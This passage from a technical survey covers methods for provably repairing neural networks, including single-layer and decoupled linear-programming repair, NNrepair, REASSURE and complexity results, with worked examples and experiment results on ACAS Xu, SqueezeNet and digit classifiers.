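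The second experiment used the ACAS Xu network that violates the "weak left" property. That property covers a whole box of inputs, so Goldberger and colleagues put their point repair inside a loop. They started from one known violation, found the smallest repair for it, and used a verifier to check whether the repaired network satisfied the property throughout the box. Whenever the verifier found another violation, they repaired it together with all the earlier ones.

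If the loop stops, its result is the smallest last-layer repair for the whole box, because no repair of the box can be smaller than the smallest repair of some points in it. But the loop isn't guaranteed to stop, and here the researchers gave up after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repair. The violations lay far apart, so correcting one did little to correct the next.

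Sotoudeh and Thakur later remarked that the method had repaired only three points after running for a few days. This is accurate but misleading about the cause, because the loop stalled in verification. The three repairs altered one or two output weights by at most about 0.003. The running time mostly reflects how long it takes to check a region, rather than to correct three points. Goldberger and colleagues report no other running times.

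### Changing several layers

Refaeli and Katz wanted smaller repairs than changing a single layer allows. Their tool, 3M-DNN, cuts the network in two at a chosen layer and picks new values for that layer's neurons on the misclassified inputs. Each half can then be repaired separately by changing one layer, so that the first half produces the chosen values and the second maps them to the right class. Because the values at the cut are fixed, the unknown weights of the two halves never multiply one another.

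In their toy example, the network misclassifies the input 1, and the smallest single-layer repair has an ℓ₁ size of 2.21. One of the values at the cut is 0.01, and a later weight magnifies it to 10. Reducing that value to 0 and then changing an output weight by 2.1 repairs the network with a total change of 2.11.

Choosing the values at the cut is difficult because there are infinitely many options, and the size of the resulting change can have several local minima. 3M-DNN tries values on a grid, either at random, by always moving to the neighbour that gives the smallest change, or with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that also explores less promising moves. Any repair it returns is correct on the listed inputs if the underlying verifier is sound, but the tool no longer proves that the repair is the smallest.

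Repairing two layers instead of only the last one barely reduced the largest weight change. Refaeli and Katz ran 2,000 tests with one misclassified digit and 2,000 with two, on a network with six hidden layers of 20 units. With one digit, the largest weight change averaged 0.0305 for two-layer repairs and 0.0307 for last-layer repairs. With two digits, the averages were 0.0459 and 0.0464. The last-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer method took longer and had a limit of 1,000 seconds. The only three-layer repair came from an hour-long search and changed a weight by 0.25, more than any last-layer repair of a single digit.

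To save time, these tests allowed changes only to the last layer of each half. In a separate set of 100 single-digit tests without that restriction, the average change was 0.0133, less than half as large. The inputs differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the freedom to choose the best layer matters more than the ability to change two.

### NNrepair and its target patterns

Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, combined a solver with the fault localisation of the search-based tools. For a hidden layer, NNrepair first learns from training images which activation pattern usually accompanies each correct answer. In the researchers' example, inputs that the network correctly places in class 0 switch the first unit of a layer off and the second on. A misclassified input switches both on, so the first unit becomes the suspect. NNrepair then scores each weight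 leading into that unit by

(average of |activation × weight| on misclassified inputs) − (the same average on correct inputs)

and frees the weights with the highest scores.

With one free weight, turning the suspect unit off for the misclassified input in the example requires 0.875 + 2.75δ ≤ 0. Z3, an SMT solver, returns δ = −0.4. A change of −0.32 would have been enough, but NNrepair keeps changes small without minimizing them. The target pattern specifies which units should be on, so the solver has no cases to search. But relying on the pattern makes the repair less certain, because an input that shows the right pattern will probably, but not necessarily, be classified correctly. For the last layer, NNrepair uses the inequalities between class scores directly instead of patterns.

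Solving for all classes at once proved too hard, so NNrepair produces a separate repaired network, or "expert", for each class and then combines them, for example by voting or by merging their weight changes. Usman and colleagues tested it on three kinds of fault:

- In a digit classifier with a backdoor, where a white square in the corner triggers the answer 7, accuracy on marked images rose from 10.4% to 55.9%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 98.6% to 95.5%. On a similar CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy on marked images rose only from 15.9% to 19.7%.
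- On digits that an attacker had altered slightly to cause errors, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.8%.
- On ordinary test images, accuracy rose by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Two of the four ways of combining the experts produced the best backdoor result, a gain of 45.6 points, and the other two produced no gain. The reported figures are also the best on the test images themselves, so they overstate how well the tool works.

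Z3 took less than a minute per expert, but generating its constraints took 15 to 60 minutes. The last-layer problems were small, with five free weights per class, and adding more inputs often left them without a solution. Each last-layer expert is correct on the inputs given to the solver, but combining the experts can undo this. Although NNrepair uses a solver, Usman and colleagues state that it offers no formal guarantees.

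### How hard repair is in theory

Goldberger and colleagues translated single-layer point repair into verification, which is NP-complete, so repair is no harder than verification. This doesn't show that repair is hard, since an easy problem can also be translated into a hard one. Its hardness follows from a result about training. In *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, Manurangsi and Reichman (2018) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the sum of two ReLUs can fit a given list of points exactly. This is the same as repairing the first layer of a tiny network with no limit on the size of the change.

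A single ReLU is easy to fit exactly because the conditions on its input are linear. An output of 3 requires an input of 3, and an output of 0 requires an input of at most 0. When the outputs of two ReLUs must add up to 3, either one or both may be on, and this choice arises for every point. The decoupled networks of Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid these choices by keeping the original activation patterns.

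Changing several layers is harder still, because unknown weights then multiply one another. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), Wurm studied whether weights that may each vary within a narrow range can make a network produce a given output. Wurm was concerned with hardware faults, but this is also a repair problem when the input is fixed and the output is the desired one. It is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This holds even for one input and a network with no ReLUs, provided that some weights appear in two places, as they do in image classifiers. Narrowing the permitted ranges doesn't make the problem easier. Known algorithms for such systems take time exponential in the number of variables (*New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*,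 2026).

Wurm's paper, dated September 2026, also classifies region repair, the problem of deciding whether changing at most k weights can make the network satisfy its specification on every input in a region. Because only k weights can change, the problem includes choosing which ones. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method that runs a solver on increasingly large sets of free weights. The ACAS Xu network has about 89 million pairs of weights, before counting larger sets.

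Wurm shows that the problem lies in the class Σ₂ᵖ if each changed weight must take one of finitely many values. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in this class if it has help from an imaginary device that instantly answers questions of the form "does this hold for every input?", whereas for a problem in NP it needs no such help. Checking a proposed repair of a region raises a question of this form, because the repaired network must be verified for every input in the region.

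If the weights can take any real values, the problem lies in ∃∀ℝ. This is the class of problems that involve deciding whether real numbers exist such that a set of polynomial conditions holds for all values of some other real variables. In repair, the first numbers are the new weights, and the other variables are the inputs and the values of the network's units. The conditions are polynomial because unknown weights multiply unknown inputs.

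Both results are upper bounds on the difficulty of repair. Wurm conjectures that repair is also complete for each class, meaning as hard as any problem in it. If the conjecture holds for the grid, and if certain complexity classes are different, as most theorists believe, then a loop like the one Goldberger and colleagues ran on ACAS Xu cannot always finish within a polynomial number of rounds.

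## Repair by linear programming, 2021

Sotoudeh and Thakur first modify the network so that every unit stays on or off exactly as in the original, however the repair changes the weights. The solver then doesn't have to search through on-and-off cases, and finding the smallest repair of any one layer becomes a linear program. The specification can be a list of inputs, as in the work of Goldberger and colleagues, or it can cover every input on a line or in a flat polygon.

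### One weight, two jobs

Their example network has one input, three hidden units and one output:

N(x) = −ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

For positive x, the first unit is off, which leaves the two-unit formula from the earlier example. Between −1 and 2, the network has three linear regions, with borders at 0 and 1.

Let w be the weight from the input to the third unit, which computes ReLU(wx − 1). The weight determines both where the unit switches on, at x = 1/w, and the output beyond that point, −x + (wx − 1), which is a line with slope w − 1.

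Sotoudeh and Thakur call this double role "coupling". A repair needs only the change in slope. If the borders stayed fixed, the output at any given input would be a linear function of w.

### The decoupled network

A decoupled network holds two copies of the weights, an activation copy and a value copy. An input v is first run through the activation copy in the ordinary way to determine which units are on. Then v is run through the value copy, where each unit passes its input on unchanged if the corresponding unit in the activation copy was on, and outputs zero otherwise. The result of the value copy is the network's output.

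In symbols, let Aᵢ and Vᵢ be the weights of layer i in the two copies, and let aᵢ and zᵢ be the outputs of that layer. A unit's constant counts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Both copies start from the same input, a₀ = z₀ = v, and then

aᵢ = ReLU(Aᵢaᵢ₋₁) and zᵢ = DᵢVᵢzᵢ₋₁,

where Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on in the activation copy and a 0 for every unit that is off. A last layer without a ReLU has 1s throughout.

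Both copies start with the original weights, so the decoupled network initially computes the same function as the original. If the two copies agree up to some layer, each unit in the next layer receives the same input as its counterpart. Both units pass on the input if it is positive and output zero if it is negative, so the copies agree on this layer too.

A repair changes only the value copy. If the third unit's weight becomes 2 in that copy and remains 1 in the activation copy, the border stays at x = 1. To the left of the border the output is still −x, and to the right it is −x + (2x − 1) = x − 1. At x = 0.75 the output is still −0.75, whereas the same change in the ordinary network raised it to −0.25.

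But the function now jumps from −1 to 0 as x passes 1. Once its two copies differ, a decoupled network generally loses the continuity that every ordinary ReLU network has.

### Why the output is linear in one layer

Fix an input v and change the value weights of a single layer j from Vⱼ to Vⱼ + Δ. The activation copy is untouched, so every matrix Dᵢ stays the same. The layers before j are also untouched, so zⱼ₋₁ is a list of known numbers. The output of layer j is

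Dⱼ(Vⱼ + Δ)zⱼ₋₁ = DⱼVⱼzⱼ₋₁ + DⱼΔzⱼ₋₁.

Each entry on the right is a known number plus a sum of unknowns from Δ, each multiplied by a known number. Every later layer multiplies this list by the known matrix DᵢVᵢ, which can only turn sums of this kind into other sums of this kind. At the end of the network, therefore,

N′(v) = N(v) + Jδ,

where δ lists the entries of Δ and J is a matrix of known numbers with one row per output and one column per weight.

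J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the weights. The formula is exact for weight changes of any size in a decoupled network, but in an ordinary network it is an approximation that holds for small changes. The formula fails if two layers change at once, because unknowns from one layer then multiply unknowns from the other.

Point repair works for nearly any activation function in use, not only ReLU. For a smooth function such as tanh, a unit in the value copy uses the tangent to the curve at its twin's input. The tangent touches the curve at that point, so the network still computes the same outputs before repair. The proof still holds because the tangent is a straight line.

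Sotoudeh and Thakur mention an earlier design, the GaLU network of 2019, that also separates activations from values. It rejoins them after every layer, so a network with several layers loses the linearity that repair needs.

### Two points, worked by hand

The point specification for the example network requires the output at 0.5 to move from −0.5 into the range −1 to −0.8, and the output at 1.5 to move from −1 into the range −0.2 to 0. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights from the input to the three hidden units, and Δ₄ the change to the third unit's constant.

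At 0.5 only the second unit is on, so

N′(0.5) = −0.5(1 + Δ₂) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂.

At 1.5 the second and third units are on, so

N′(1.5) = −1.5(1 + Δ₂) + 1.5(1 + Δ₃) + (−1 + Δ₄) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

Δ₁ drops out because the first unit is off at both inputs. The linear program has to satisfy

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8 and −0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.

The first pair of inequalities puts Δ₂ between 0.6 and 1. A larger Δ₂ lowers the output at 1.5, which the other changes would have to offset, so the smallest total change has Δ₂ = 0.6. The second pair now requires 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ to be at least 1.7. Under the ℓ₁ norm, the smallest change that achieves this uses only Δ₃, because each unit of Δ₃ adds 1.5 to the sum, compared with 1 for Δ₄. That gives Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.133 and Δ₄ = 0. The repaired outputs are −0.8 and −0.2, both just inside their ranges.

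The choice of norm changes the repair even in this small example. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the solver would set both Δ₃ and Δ₄ to 0.68, which reduces the largest change from 1.133 to 0.68 but increases the total from 1.733 to 1.96.

Copying the ℓ₁ solution into an ordinary network would undo the repair. The third unit would compute ReLU(2.133x − 1), which is positive when x is above about 0.47. At x = 0.5, it would raise the output from −0.8 to about −0.73, outside the required range.

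The decoupled version avoids this error, but its output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1, where the original output was −1. The two points do not constrain the output between them.

### From an interval to its corners

Suppose instead that the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The border at 1 divides this interval into two pieces, and on each piece the network is a straight line. A straight line stays between two limits if its endpoints do. So it is enough to constrain the output at 0.5 and 1 for the first piece, and at 1 and 1.5 for the second:

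−0.8 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.4,

−0.8 ≤ −1 − Δ₂ ≤ −0.4,

−0.8 ≤ −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ −0.4,

−0.8 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ −0.4.

The first line requires Δ₂ ≥ −0.2 and the second requires Δ₂ ≤ −0.2, so Δ₂ must be −0.2. With Δ₃ and Δ₄ left at zero, the outputs at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 are −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, and the outputs for all inputs in between are correct too.

The input 1 appears twice because it belongs to both pieces. After a repair the two lines may no longer meet there, so each needs its own constraint. With only one constraint, the other line would be unchecked near the border. In general, Sotoudeh and Thakur compute the Jacobian at a corner once for every region that shares it, using the activation pattern inside that region.

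The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. A linear region is a polytope, and any point x in it is a weighted average of the corners c₁, …, cₖ, with weights λ₁, …, λₖ that are never negative and add up to 1. On the region, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so its output at x is the same weighted average of its outputs at the corners. If the specification is a list of inequalities AN′(x) ≤ b, then

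AN′(x) = λ₁AN′(c₁) + … + λₖAN′(cₖ) ≤ (λ₁ + … + λₖ)b = b.

Correct corners thus guarantee a correct region, and the corner constraints are no stricter than necessary.

This works only because the regions are known before the repair starts. In an ordinary network, changing an early layer moves the regions' borders and corners, so a list of corners made beforehand would be out of date. In the decoupled network, the borders stay fixed because the activation copy does not change. Region repair also needs activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, because a curve can leave the allowed range between two correct endpoints.

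### What the theorems cover

For a list of points, Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that any network their method returns satisfies the specification, that the change is the smallest possible for the chosen layer, and that the method runs in polynomial time. If the solver finds no solution, no change to that layer of the decoupled network would satisfy the specification. They prove the same for polytopes, except that the running time depends on the number of corners as well as the size of the specification.

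The repair is the smallest only among changes to a single layer, as measured by one norm. A user can run the method on every layer and pick the smallest result, but a repair that changes two layers could be smaller still.

A proof that no repair exists applies only to the decoupled network, because the ordinary network can reach different outputs. Suppose a network with a single unit, ReLU(wx), starts with w = 1 and must output 1 at x = −1. In the decoupled version the unit is off at −1 and stays off, so the output is 0 for every w and the solver reports that no repair exists. In the ordinary network, setting w = −1 gives the required output. The decoupled network can also produce outputs that the ordinary one cannot. If the required output is −1 at x = 1, the decoupled unit is on and can pass on a negative number, which a ReLU never outputs. The proofs that two SqueezeNet layers could not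 be repaired for all 752 photographs therefore do not apply to the same layers of the ordinary SqueezeNet.

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, add that the repaired network is discontinuous and has twice as many parameters. The two copies differ in only one layer, so software could avoid part of the doubling by storing the other layers once, but it would still have to run two passes from that layer on for every input. Fu and Li's main objection is that repairing one input can alter the output on inputs far away, even when the change in the weights is small. Methods that address these objections appeared within two years.

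### How many corners there are

The polynomial-time guarantee for polytopes depends on the number of linear regions, which grows quickly with dimension. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of m units, each unit switches along a straight line in the plane. If these m lines are in general position, they cut the plane into 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions, or roughly m²/2. With n inputs, the count is roughly mⁿ/n! when m is much larger than n.

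Deeper networks can have far more regions, up to a number exponential in depth, but in practice they seem not to. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that for random weights the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (Tm)ⁿ/n!, where m is now the total number of units and T is a constant that depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the biases. They also counted regions in flat cross-sections of the input space of digit classifiers, and found that the count began near m²/2 and changed little during training.

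For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, the rule of thumb mⁿ/n! gives about 45,000 regions in a plane and about 20 billion in the full five-dimensional input space. A particular box of inputs contains only some of these, but the number grows so quickly with dimension that listing them soon becomes impractical.

Finding the linear regions along a line presents little difficulty. Hanin and Rolnick's *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) suggests that the number of regions along any fixed curve in the input space, including a straight line, grows only in proportion to the number of units. Sotoudeh and Thakur's earlier *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a polynomial-time method for finding the regions on a line when the number of layers is fixed. Their tool *SyReNN* (2021) extends this method to flat polygons. It takes the network one layer at a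 time and divides the line or polygon along the borders where that layer's units switch.

Finding the corners of each region is a separate problem in higher dimensions. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) note in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for listing the corners of a general polytope from its inequalities. Even a box has 32 corners in five dimensions and 2⁷⁸⁴ in the 784 dimensions of a small digit image.

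The limit of two dimensions comes from the region-finding tool, not the linear program. Fu and Li used other software to find regions and corners in HCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs and 125 hidden units. They then repaired 87 faulty regions with the decoupled method. Listing the corners took 25 seconds, and solving the linear program took less than one second.

### SqueezeNet and the choice of layer

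Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with two kinds of fine-tuning. One adjusted all the weights by gradient descent until every repair input was correct. The other adjusted a single layer and penalised large changes. It held back a quarter of the repair inputs and stopped when accuracy on those began to fall. All experiments ran on ordinary processors with the commercial solver Gurobi.

They repaired SqueezeNet on 100, 200, 400 and all 752 of the hard photographs. The table gives the drawdown, in percentage points, on about 500 ordinary ImageNet photographs.

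| Photographs repaired | Linear program, best layer | Linear program, worst layer | Fine-tuning, two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 8.2 and 10.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 11.1 and 13.8 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 13.4 and 15.4 |

With all 752 photographs, repairing the best layer left SqueezeNet about 88% accurate on ordinary pictures, compared with about 80% and 78% after fine-tuning with two different settings. The repair took eight and a half minutes, probably spent mostly on computing Jacobians, for which the researchers had only a slow routine. Fine-tuning took 82 minutes with one setting and 153 with the other. Fine-tuning a single layer did not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, but it never raised accuracy on the hard ones above 28%.

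The comparison favours the linear program in one respect, because the researchers repaired every layer and reported the one with the least drawdown on the same 500 photographs used in the results. Fine-tuning had only the two settings, which came from a small manual search. An owner choosing a layer this way would have to repair all of them, which took four hours and ten minutes in sequence, or 86 minutes in parallel. Later layers did consistently better, so trying those first would save time.

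The spread between layers also weakens the researchers' explanation that drawdown is low because the repair is guaranteed to be minimal. Every repair in the table was minimal for its layer, including the one with a drawdown of 58.8 points. The choice of layer limits drawdown much more than minimality does, and there is no theorem for choosing the layer.

Fu and Li ran a similar test on a modified AlexNet, an older image classifier with around 60 million parameters, again using photographs from Hendrycks and colleagues' collection. They changed only the last layer. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 83.1% to 82.1% after repairing 10 photographs, to 80.1% after 20 and to 68.9% after 50. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy more each time, to 66.9% after 50 photographs. Retraining with the original data kept accuracy at 82.1% but corrected only 96% of the 50 photographs. Fu and Li were promoting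 a rival method, and changing another layer might have worked better. Still, their results agree with Sotoudeh and Thakur's main finding that linear programming reduces accuracy on ordinary images less than fine-tuning does, and suggest that the difference can be small.

### Fog on handwritten digits

The second experiment tested repair along lines. The network classifies handwritten digits, has three layers and 88,010 parameters, and is 96.5% accurate on clean images but about 20% accurate on images with artificial fog. For each digit in the repair set, Sotoudeh and Thakur took the clean image I and the foggy image I′ and required the correct label for every blend (1 − t)I + tI′ with t from 0 to 1. This covers all strengths of fog on that digit, provided that blending the two images approximates thinner fog well.

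A hundred such lines produced 16,024 corner points, or about 160 per line. Each region on a line contributes two endpoints, so a line crossed about 80 regions on average. Finding all the corner points took one second.

Fine-tuning used the same number of points, drawn at random from the lines. The researchers measured drawdown on 10,000 clean test images and generalisation on the foggy versions of the same images. Each cell in the table gives drawdown and then generalisation, in percentage points.

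| Lines | Linear program, second layer | Linear program, last layer | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 / 30.7 | 5.7 / 32.1 | 56.0 / 4.2 | 8.3 / 27.5 |
| 25 | 1.8 / 35.5 | 5.5 / 38.3 | 36.5 / 22.4 | 3.8 / 51.0 |
| 50 | 2.6 / 38.3 | 5.9 / 44.5 | 85.2 / −8.2 | 4.7 / 55.8 |
| 100 | 2.4 / 42.9 | 5.9 / 46.0 | 31.4 / 37.7 | 3.2 / 60.0 |

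With ten lines, the linear program was better on both measures. With more lines, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate generalised much better. With 100 lines, fine-tuning classified 79.5% of the foggy test images correctly, compared with 62.4% and 65.5% for the two linear-program repairs. It did less damage to clean images than repairing the last layer, and 0.8 points more than repairing the second. It took 1.6 seconds, while the linear program took 18 seconds for the last layer and almost 11 minutes for the second.

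Sotoudeh and Thakur write that fine-tuning generalised slightly better in some scenarios but had higher drawdown. This understates its advantage, because fine-tuning led by 11 to 18 points whenever there were at least 25 lines, and its drawdown was higher only in comparison with repairing the second layer. The fine-tuned network would have been better for an owner who cares mainly about foggy digits in general.

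Fine-tuning was risky at the higher learning rate. With 50 lines, it got stuck, and after 1,000 passes through the data the network did no better than guessing. With ten lines, it finished, but accuracy on clean digits dropped by 56 points. The linear program has no learning rate to choose. It also guarantees the right label for every blend on the 100 lines, whereas fine-tuning used only a sample of them. Neither method guarantees anything about other digits, and the generalisation figures measure performance on those.

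The researchers did not repair the first layer. It takes all 784 pixels as input, so it has far more weights than the other layers, and the linear program would have had an unknown for each weight.

### Ten slices of ACAS Xu

The third experiment used the "weak left" property of ACAS Xu. Sotoudeh and Thakur reduced its five input dimensions to two by taking ten random flat slices through the property's box of inputs, each containing violations. To avoid the choice between two allowed advisories, they required at each corner point whichever one the faulty network preferred there.

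In the second step, the proof that correct corners make a correct region assumes that every corner satisfies the same inequalities. ACAS Xu selects the advisory with the lowest score. Suppose one corner of a region scores "clear of conflict" at 0, "weak left" at 10 and "strong left" at 1, and another corner scores them at 10, 0 and 1. Both corners are correct. Halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 1, so the network would advise "strong left", which the property forbids. The guarantee therefore holds only for regions whose corners all received the same advisory, a condition that Sotoudeh and Thakur do not discuss.

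The slices contained more than 150,000 corner points. The solver proved that only the last layer could be repaired, and repaired it. The whole process took 21.2 seconds, including seven for the linear program.

To measure generalisation, the researchers collected 5,466 violations from twelve other slices. The repaired network handled 5,176 of them (94.69%) correctly. It also made no errors on 5,466 inputs that the original network had handled correctly, so the measured drawdown was zero.

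Fine-tuning all the weights did slightly better on the other violations, leaving 216 uncorrected instead of 290. But it introduced errors on 650 of the 5,466 correct inputs, and it had still not succeeded on its own repair points when the researchers stopped it after 78 minutes. It increased the number of those points that the network got wrong from 3 to 181. The original number was low because violations are rare even within the slices.

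Fine-tuning either of the last two layers alone corrected all 5,466 violations in three seconds or less, with a drawdown under 1%. However, it left between 10 and 50 of the repair points wrong, so it did not meet the specification. On unseen inputs, it performed about as well as the linear program or slightly better.

The 290 remaining violations show that the repaired network still breaks the "weak left" property. The repair is guaranteed only on ten flat slices of a five-dimensional box. These slices have no volume, just as a line on paper has no area, so almost every input in the box lacks a guarantee. An aircraft would hardly ever meet a situation that lies exactly on a repaired slice. Safety therefore depends on how well the repair generalises, and the evidence for that comes from measurements.

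This repair changed only the last layer, so it did not depend on decoupling. The repaired network computes the same function as an ordinary ACAS Xu network with new output weights, so its output has no jumps and it needs no second copy of the network. The method was faster than Goldberger and colleagues' last-layer repair because it listed the corners of ten slices in advance instead of searching the whole box after every repair.

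The absence of drawdown may not carry over to other cases. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew the correct inputs in much the same way as the violations, so their test provides little evidence about inputs outside the property's box. When Fu and Li applied the decoupled method to the first hidden layer of HCAS and repaired all 87 faulty regions, accuracy over the network's full training data fell from about 98% to 85.6%. When they repaired only 20 regions, accuracy was even lower, at 83.1%, and 8% of the regions they checked for a mirror-image property went from correct to incorrect.

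## Repairing an ordinary network and limiting the change to a region, 2021 to 2023

Decoupled repair produces a network with two sets of weights, but the software that runs or verifies networks is designed for one. The repaired network is also slower. In tests by Tao and colleagues, a decoupled network took 0.35 seconds to classify 10,000 digits, while the original took 0.2 seconds.

A second drawback is that correcting one input can change the output on inputs far from it. Fine-tuning and the last-layer repairs of Goldberger and colleagues have the same problem.

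REASSURE, a tool that Fu and Li published in 2021, keeps a repair from changing the network's output everywhere. It leaves the trained weights unchanged and adds a small network whose output is zero except in and just around the repaired region. APRNN, which Tao and colleagues published in 2023, changes the weights of an ordinary network but keeps its structure.

### REASSURE's correction for one linear region

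REASSURE first finds the linear region that contains the faulty input. Inside that region, the input to each hidden unit is a linear function of the network's input x, so the condition that a unit stays on is a linear inequality. The inequalities for all the units, together with the limits on x, define the region A as the set of x with aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ for every i.

Fu and Li illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1,

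f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),

and must give an output between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) both units are on and the output is 2.6. The region where both are on has corners at (1, 1), (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0.2, 0.4). On it f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which ranges from 0 at (0.2, 0.4) to 3 at (1, 1).

REASSURE looks for a linear correction p(x) = c·x + d that

minimises the largest |p(x)| on A, subject to f(x) + p(x) being an allowed output for every x in A.

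It therefore minimises the change in the output, whereas earlier methods minimised the change in the weights. In the example, the output at (1, 1) has to fall by at least 1, so no correction can be smaller than that. Shrinking the output by a third is enough, which gives the correction p(x) = 1/3 − x₁ − x₂/3 and a corrected output that ranges from 0 to 2. The correction in Fu and Li's paper, −x₁/2 − x₂/2, lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) to −0.3, outside the allowed range.

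The constraint covers infinitely many inputs. It holds for all of them if it holds at the region's corners, but a region in many dimensions can have exponentially many corners. Fu and Li avoid listing them by using linear-programming duality. Multiplying the region's inequalities by non-negative numbers and adding them up can prove that a linear function never exceeds a limit on A. Here, twice x₁ ≤ 1 plus two-thirds of x₂ ≤ 1 proves that the corrected output, 2x₁ + (2/3)x₂ − 2/3, is at most 2. Duality guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the limit holds. REASSURE treats the multipliers as additional unknowns, and the problem remains a linear program whose size depends on the number of inequalities instead of the number of corners.

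### Switching the correction off elsewhere

Adding p to the output everywhere would be another global change. REASSURE therefore builds a "support network", which outputs 1 inside the region and 0 a short distance outside it. For each inequality, let sᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢ·x, which is negative when x violates the inequality. The function

r(s) = ReLU(γs + 1) − ReLU(γs)

equals 1 for s ≥ 0 and falls in a straight line to 0 at s = −1/γ, so a larger γ gives a steeper drop. With m inequalities, the support network is

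g(x) = ReLU(r(s₁) + … + r(sₘ) − m + 1).

Inside the region every term is 1, so g is 1. If any term is 0, the sum is at most m − 1, so g is 0.

The obvious patch would be the product g(x)p(x), but a ReLU network cannot multiply two varying quantities exactly. REASSURE uses

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + Kg(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + Kg(x) − K),

where K is at least as large as |p(x)| for every possible input. If g is 1, this reduces to ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which is p. If g is 0, both ReLUs are off. In between, the patch is p moved towards zero by K(1 − g), or zero if that would change its sign.

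The repaired network computes f(x) + h(x). In the example, with γ = 10 and K = 1, the output at (0.9, 0.9) falls from 2.6 to about 1.73. At (0.95, 0), just outside the region, g is 0.5 and the output falls from 1.9 to about 1.78. At (0.5, 0), the output does not change.

If two faulty regions are adjacent, their separate patches would add up on the shared border. REASSURE therefore applies the first region's correction p₁ to all the faulty regions, then p₂ − p₁ to all except the first, then p₃ − p₂ to all except the first two, and so on. The terms applied to each region sum to that region's own correction.

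### The guarantees and their conditions

Fu and Li prove that the repaired network meets the specification (soundness) and that REASSURE always finds a repair (completeness). Completeness holds because f is linear on the region, so a linear p can cancel it and put any allowed constant in its place. The running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of faulty regions.

By the locality theorem, if γ is large enough, the output stays the same on every linear region that doesn't touch a repaired one. The output on neighbouring regions may change slightly, but regions that were correct remain correct. By the minimality theorem, also for large enough γ, no other network that is linear on the repaired region and meets the specification has a smaller maximum change in output. The theorem does not cover networks that are nonlinear on that region.

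The theorems show that a large enough γ exists but don't give its value, and Fu and Li leave finding a bound to future work. A user who sets γ to 10 therefore doesn't know whether locality holds.

Fu and Li's soundness proof assumes a single specification with a convex set of allowed outputs, but a list of faulty images usually involves several classes. Tao and colleagues point out that if two inputs in the same linear region have conflicting requirements, REASSURE returns an incorrect network instead of reporting failure. If two adjacent regions have different specifications, the output on their shared border may violate both.

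### A local repair hardly generalises

Fu and Li's REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions of HCAS, the simplified collision-avoidance network, in 2.5 seconds and kept accuracy at about 98%. The decoupled method had lowered accuracy to 85.6% when it changed the first layer and to 70.5% when it changed the last. None of the 79 correct regions that Fu and Li checked for the mirror-image property became incorrect after REASSURE's repair. REASSURE also removed all 100 watermarks from Goldberger and colleagues' digit classifier and left its accuracy at 96.8%, compared with about 5% after the smallest last-layer change.

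They then repaired a digit classifier to correct its misclassifications. The classifier had two hidden layers of 256 units and a test accuracy of 98.0% before repair. The table gives test accuracy after each repair.

| Images repaired | REASSURE | Decoupled, first hidden layer | Retraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| 20 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% | 78.6% |
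| 50 | 98.5% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 96.1% | 99.0% | 81.9% |

REASSURE's apparent improvement to the classifier comes entirely from the 100 faulty images it corrected. These were taken from the 10,000-image test set, so correcting them raises test accuracy by exactly one percentage point.

Later tests confirm that REASSURE corrects almost nothing beyond the inputs it is given to repair. Tao and colleagues used it to repair three classifiers on 100 foggy digits each, and accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits did not change. A lookup table gave the same result in under a second, while REASSURE took from eight minutes to more than four hours. Ma and colleagues repeated the test with 15 kinds of image corruption, and average accuracy on other corrupted images rose only from 75.26% to 75.39%. They conclude that REASSURE "essentially acts as a look-up table", the kind of fix that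 Sinitsin and colleagues had rejected.

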